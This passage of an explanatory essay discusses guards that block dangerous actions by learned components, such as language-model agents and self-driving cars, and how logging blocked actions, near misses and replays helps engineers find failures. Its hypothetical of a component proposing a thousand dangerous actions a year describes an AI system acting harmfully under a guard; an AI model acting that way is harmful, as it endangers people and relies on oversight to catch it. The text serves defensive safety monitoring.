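Aircraft manufacturers have to collect and analyse reports of defects, and EASA expects that they may need new ways of analysing the data to find design deficiencies in learned components. They have less data to analyse when there are fewer failures to report.

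Guards can leave more evidence than elimination does, because a guard has to act and each action can be recorded. Suppose a learned component proposes 1,000 dangerous actions a year and a guard blocks 999 of them. One accident happens instead of 1,000, but investigators can still study all 1,000 cases if the guard saves the details of each. Dietterich recommends counting anomalies and near misses because they can reveal a new kind of failure before anyone gets hurt.

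A record of a blocked action is useful only if it lets engineers run the case again. For a language-model agent, the record must include the action, the text the model had read, and the exact versions of the model and the rule. Android's engineers learned how much the details matter when their memory allocator stopped an overflow but produced crash reports that didn't identify it. Storing complete records also creates a new target for thieves, since an email agent's log, for example, would contain its user's private messages.

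A count of blocked actions may rise because the component has got worse, because more people are using it, or because someone has made the guard more sensitive. Dividing by operating hours removes the effect of heavier use, and rerunning old cases through the new guard can show whether its sensitivity has changed. Engineers also don't know which blocked actions would have done harm, but they can find out for some by replaying them in a simulator without the guard.

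The log also contains only what the guard detects. Dietterich imagines a car that must stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps out of the way. The car's records show that it kept its distance, so it reports no problem. But it would have broken the rule if she had stood still. To count this as a near miss, the software has to work that out, which requires a model of how the car's behaviour affects the people around it. Dietterich proposes this as research still to be done.

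To diagnose an anomaly automatically, Dietterich says, an engineer would need a model of which components influence which, and a way to work back from the anomaly to the parts that might have contributed. A log can't supply either, but it can preserve the cases until someone has the time or the tools to explain them. Developers can make some repairs before then. A self-driving car could add a newly discovered hazard to the places its route planner avoids, and its developers could collect examples of an unfamiliar vehicle and retrain the perception system to recognise it, as the National Academies recommend. They would then have to test the new version and check again that every rule around it still holds.
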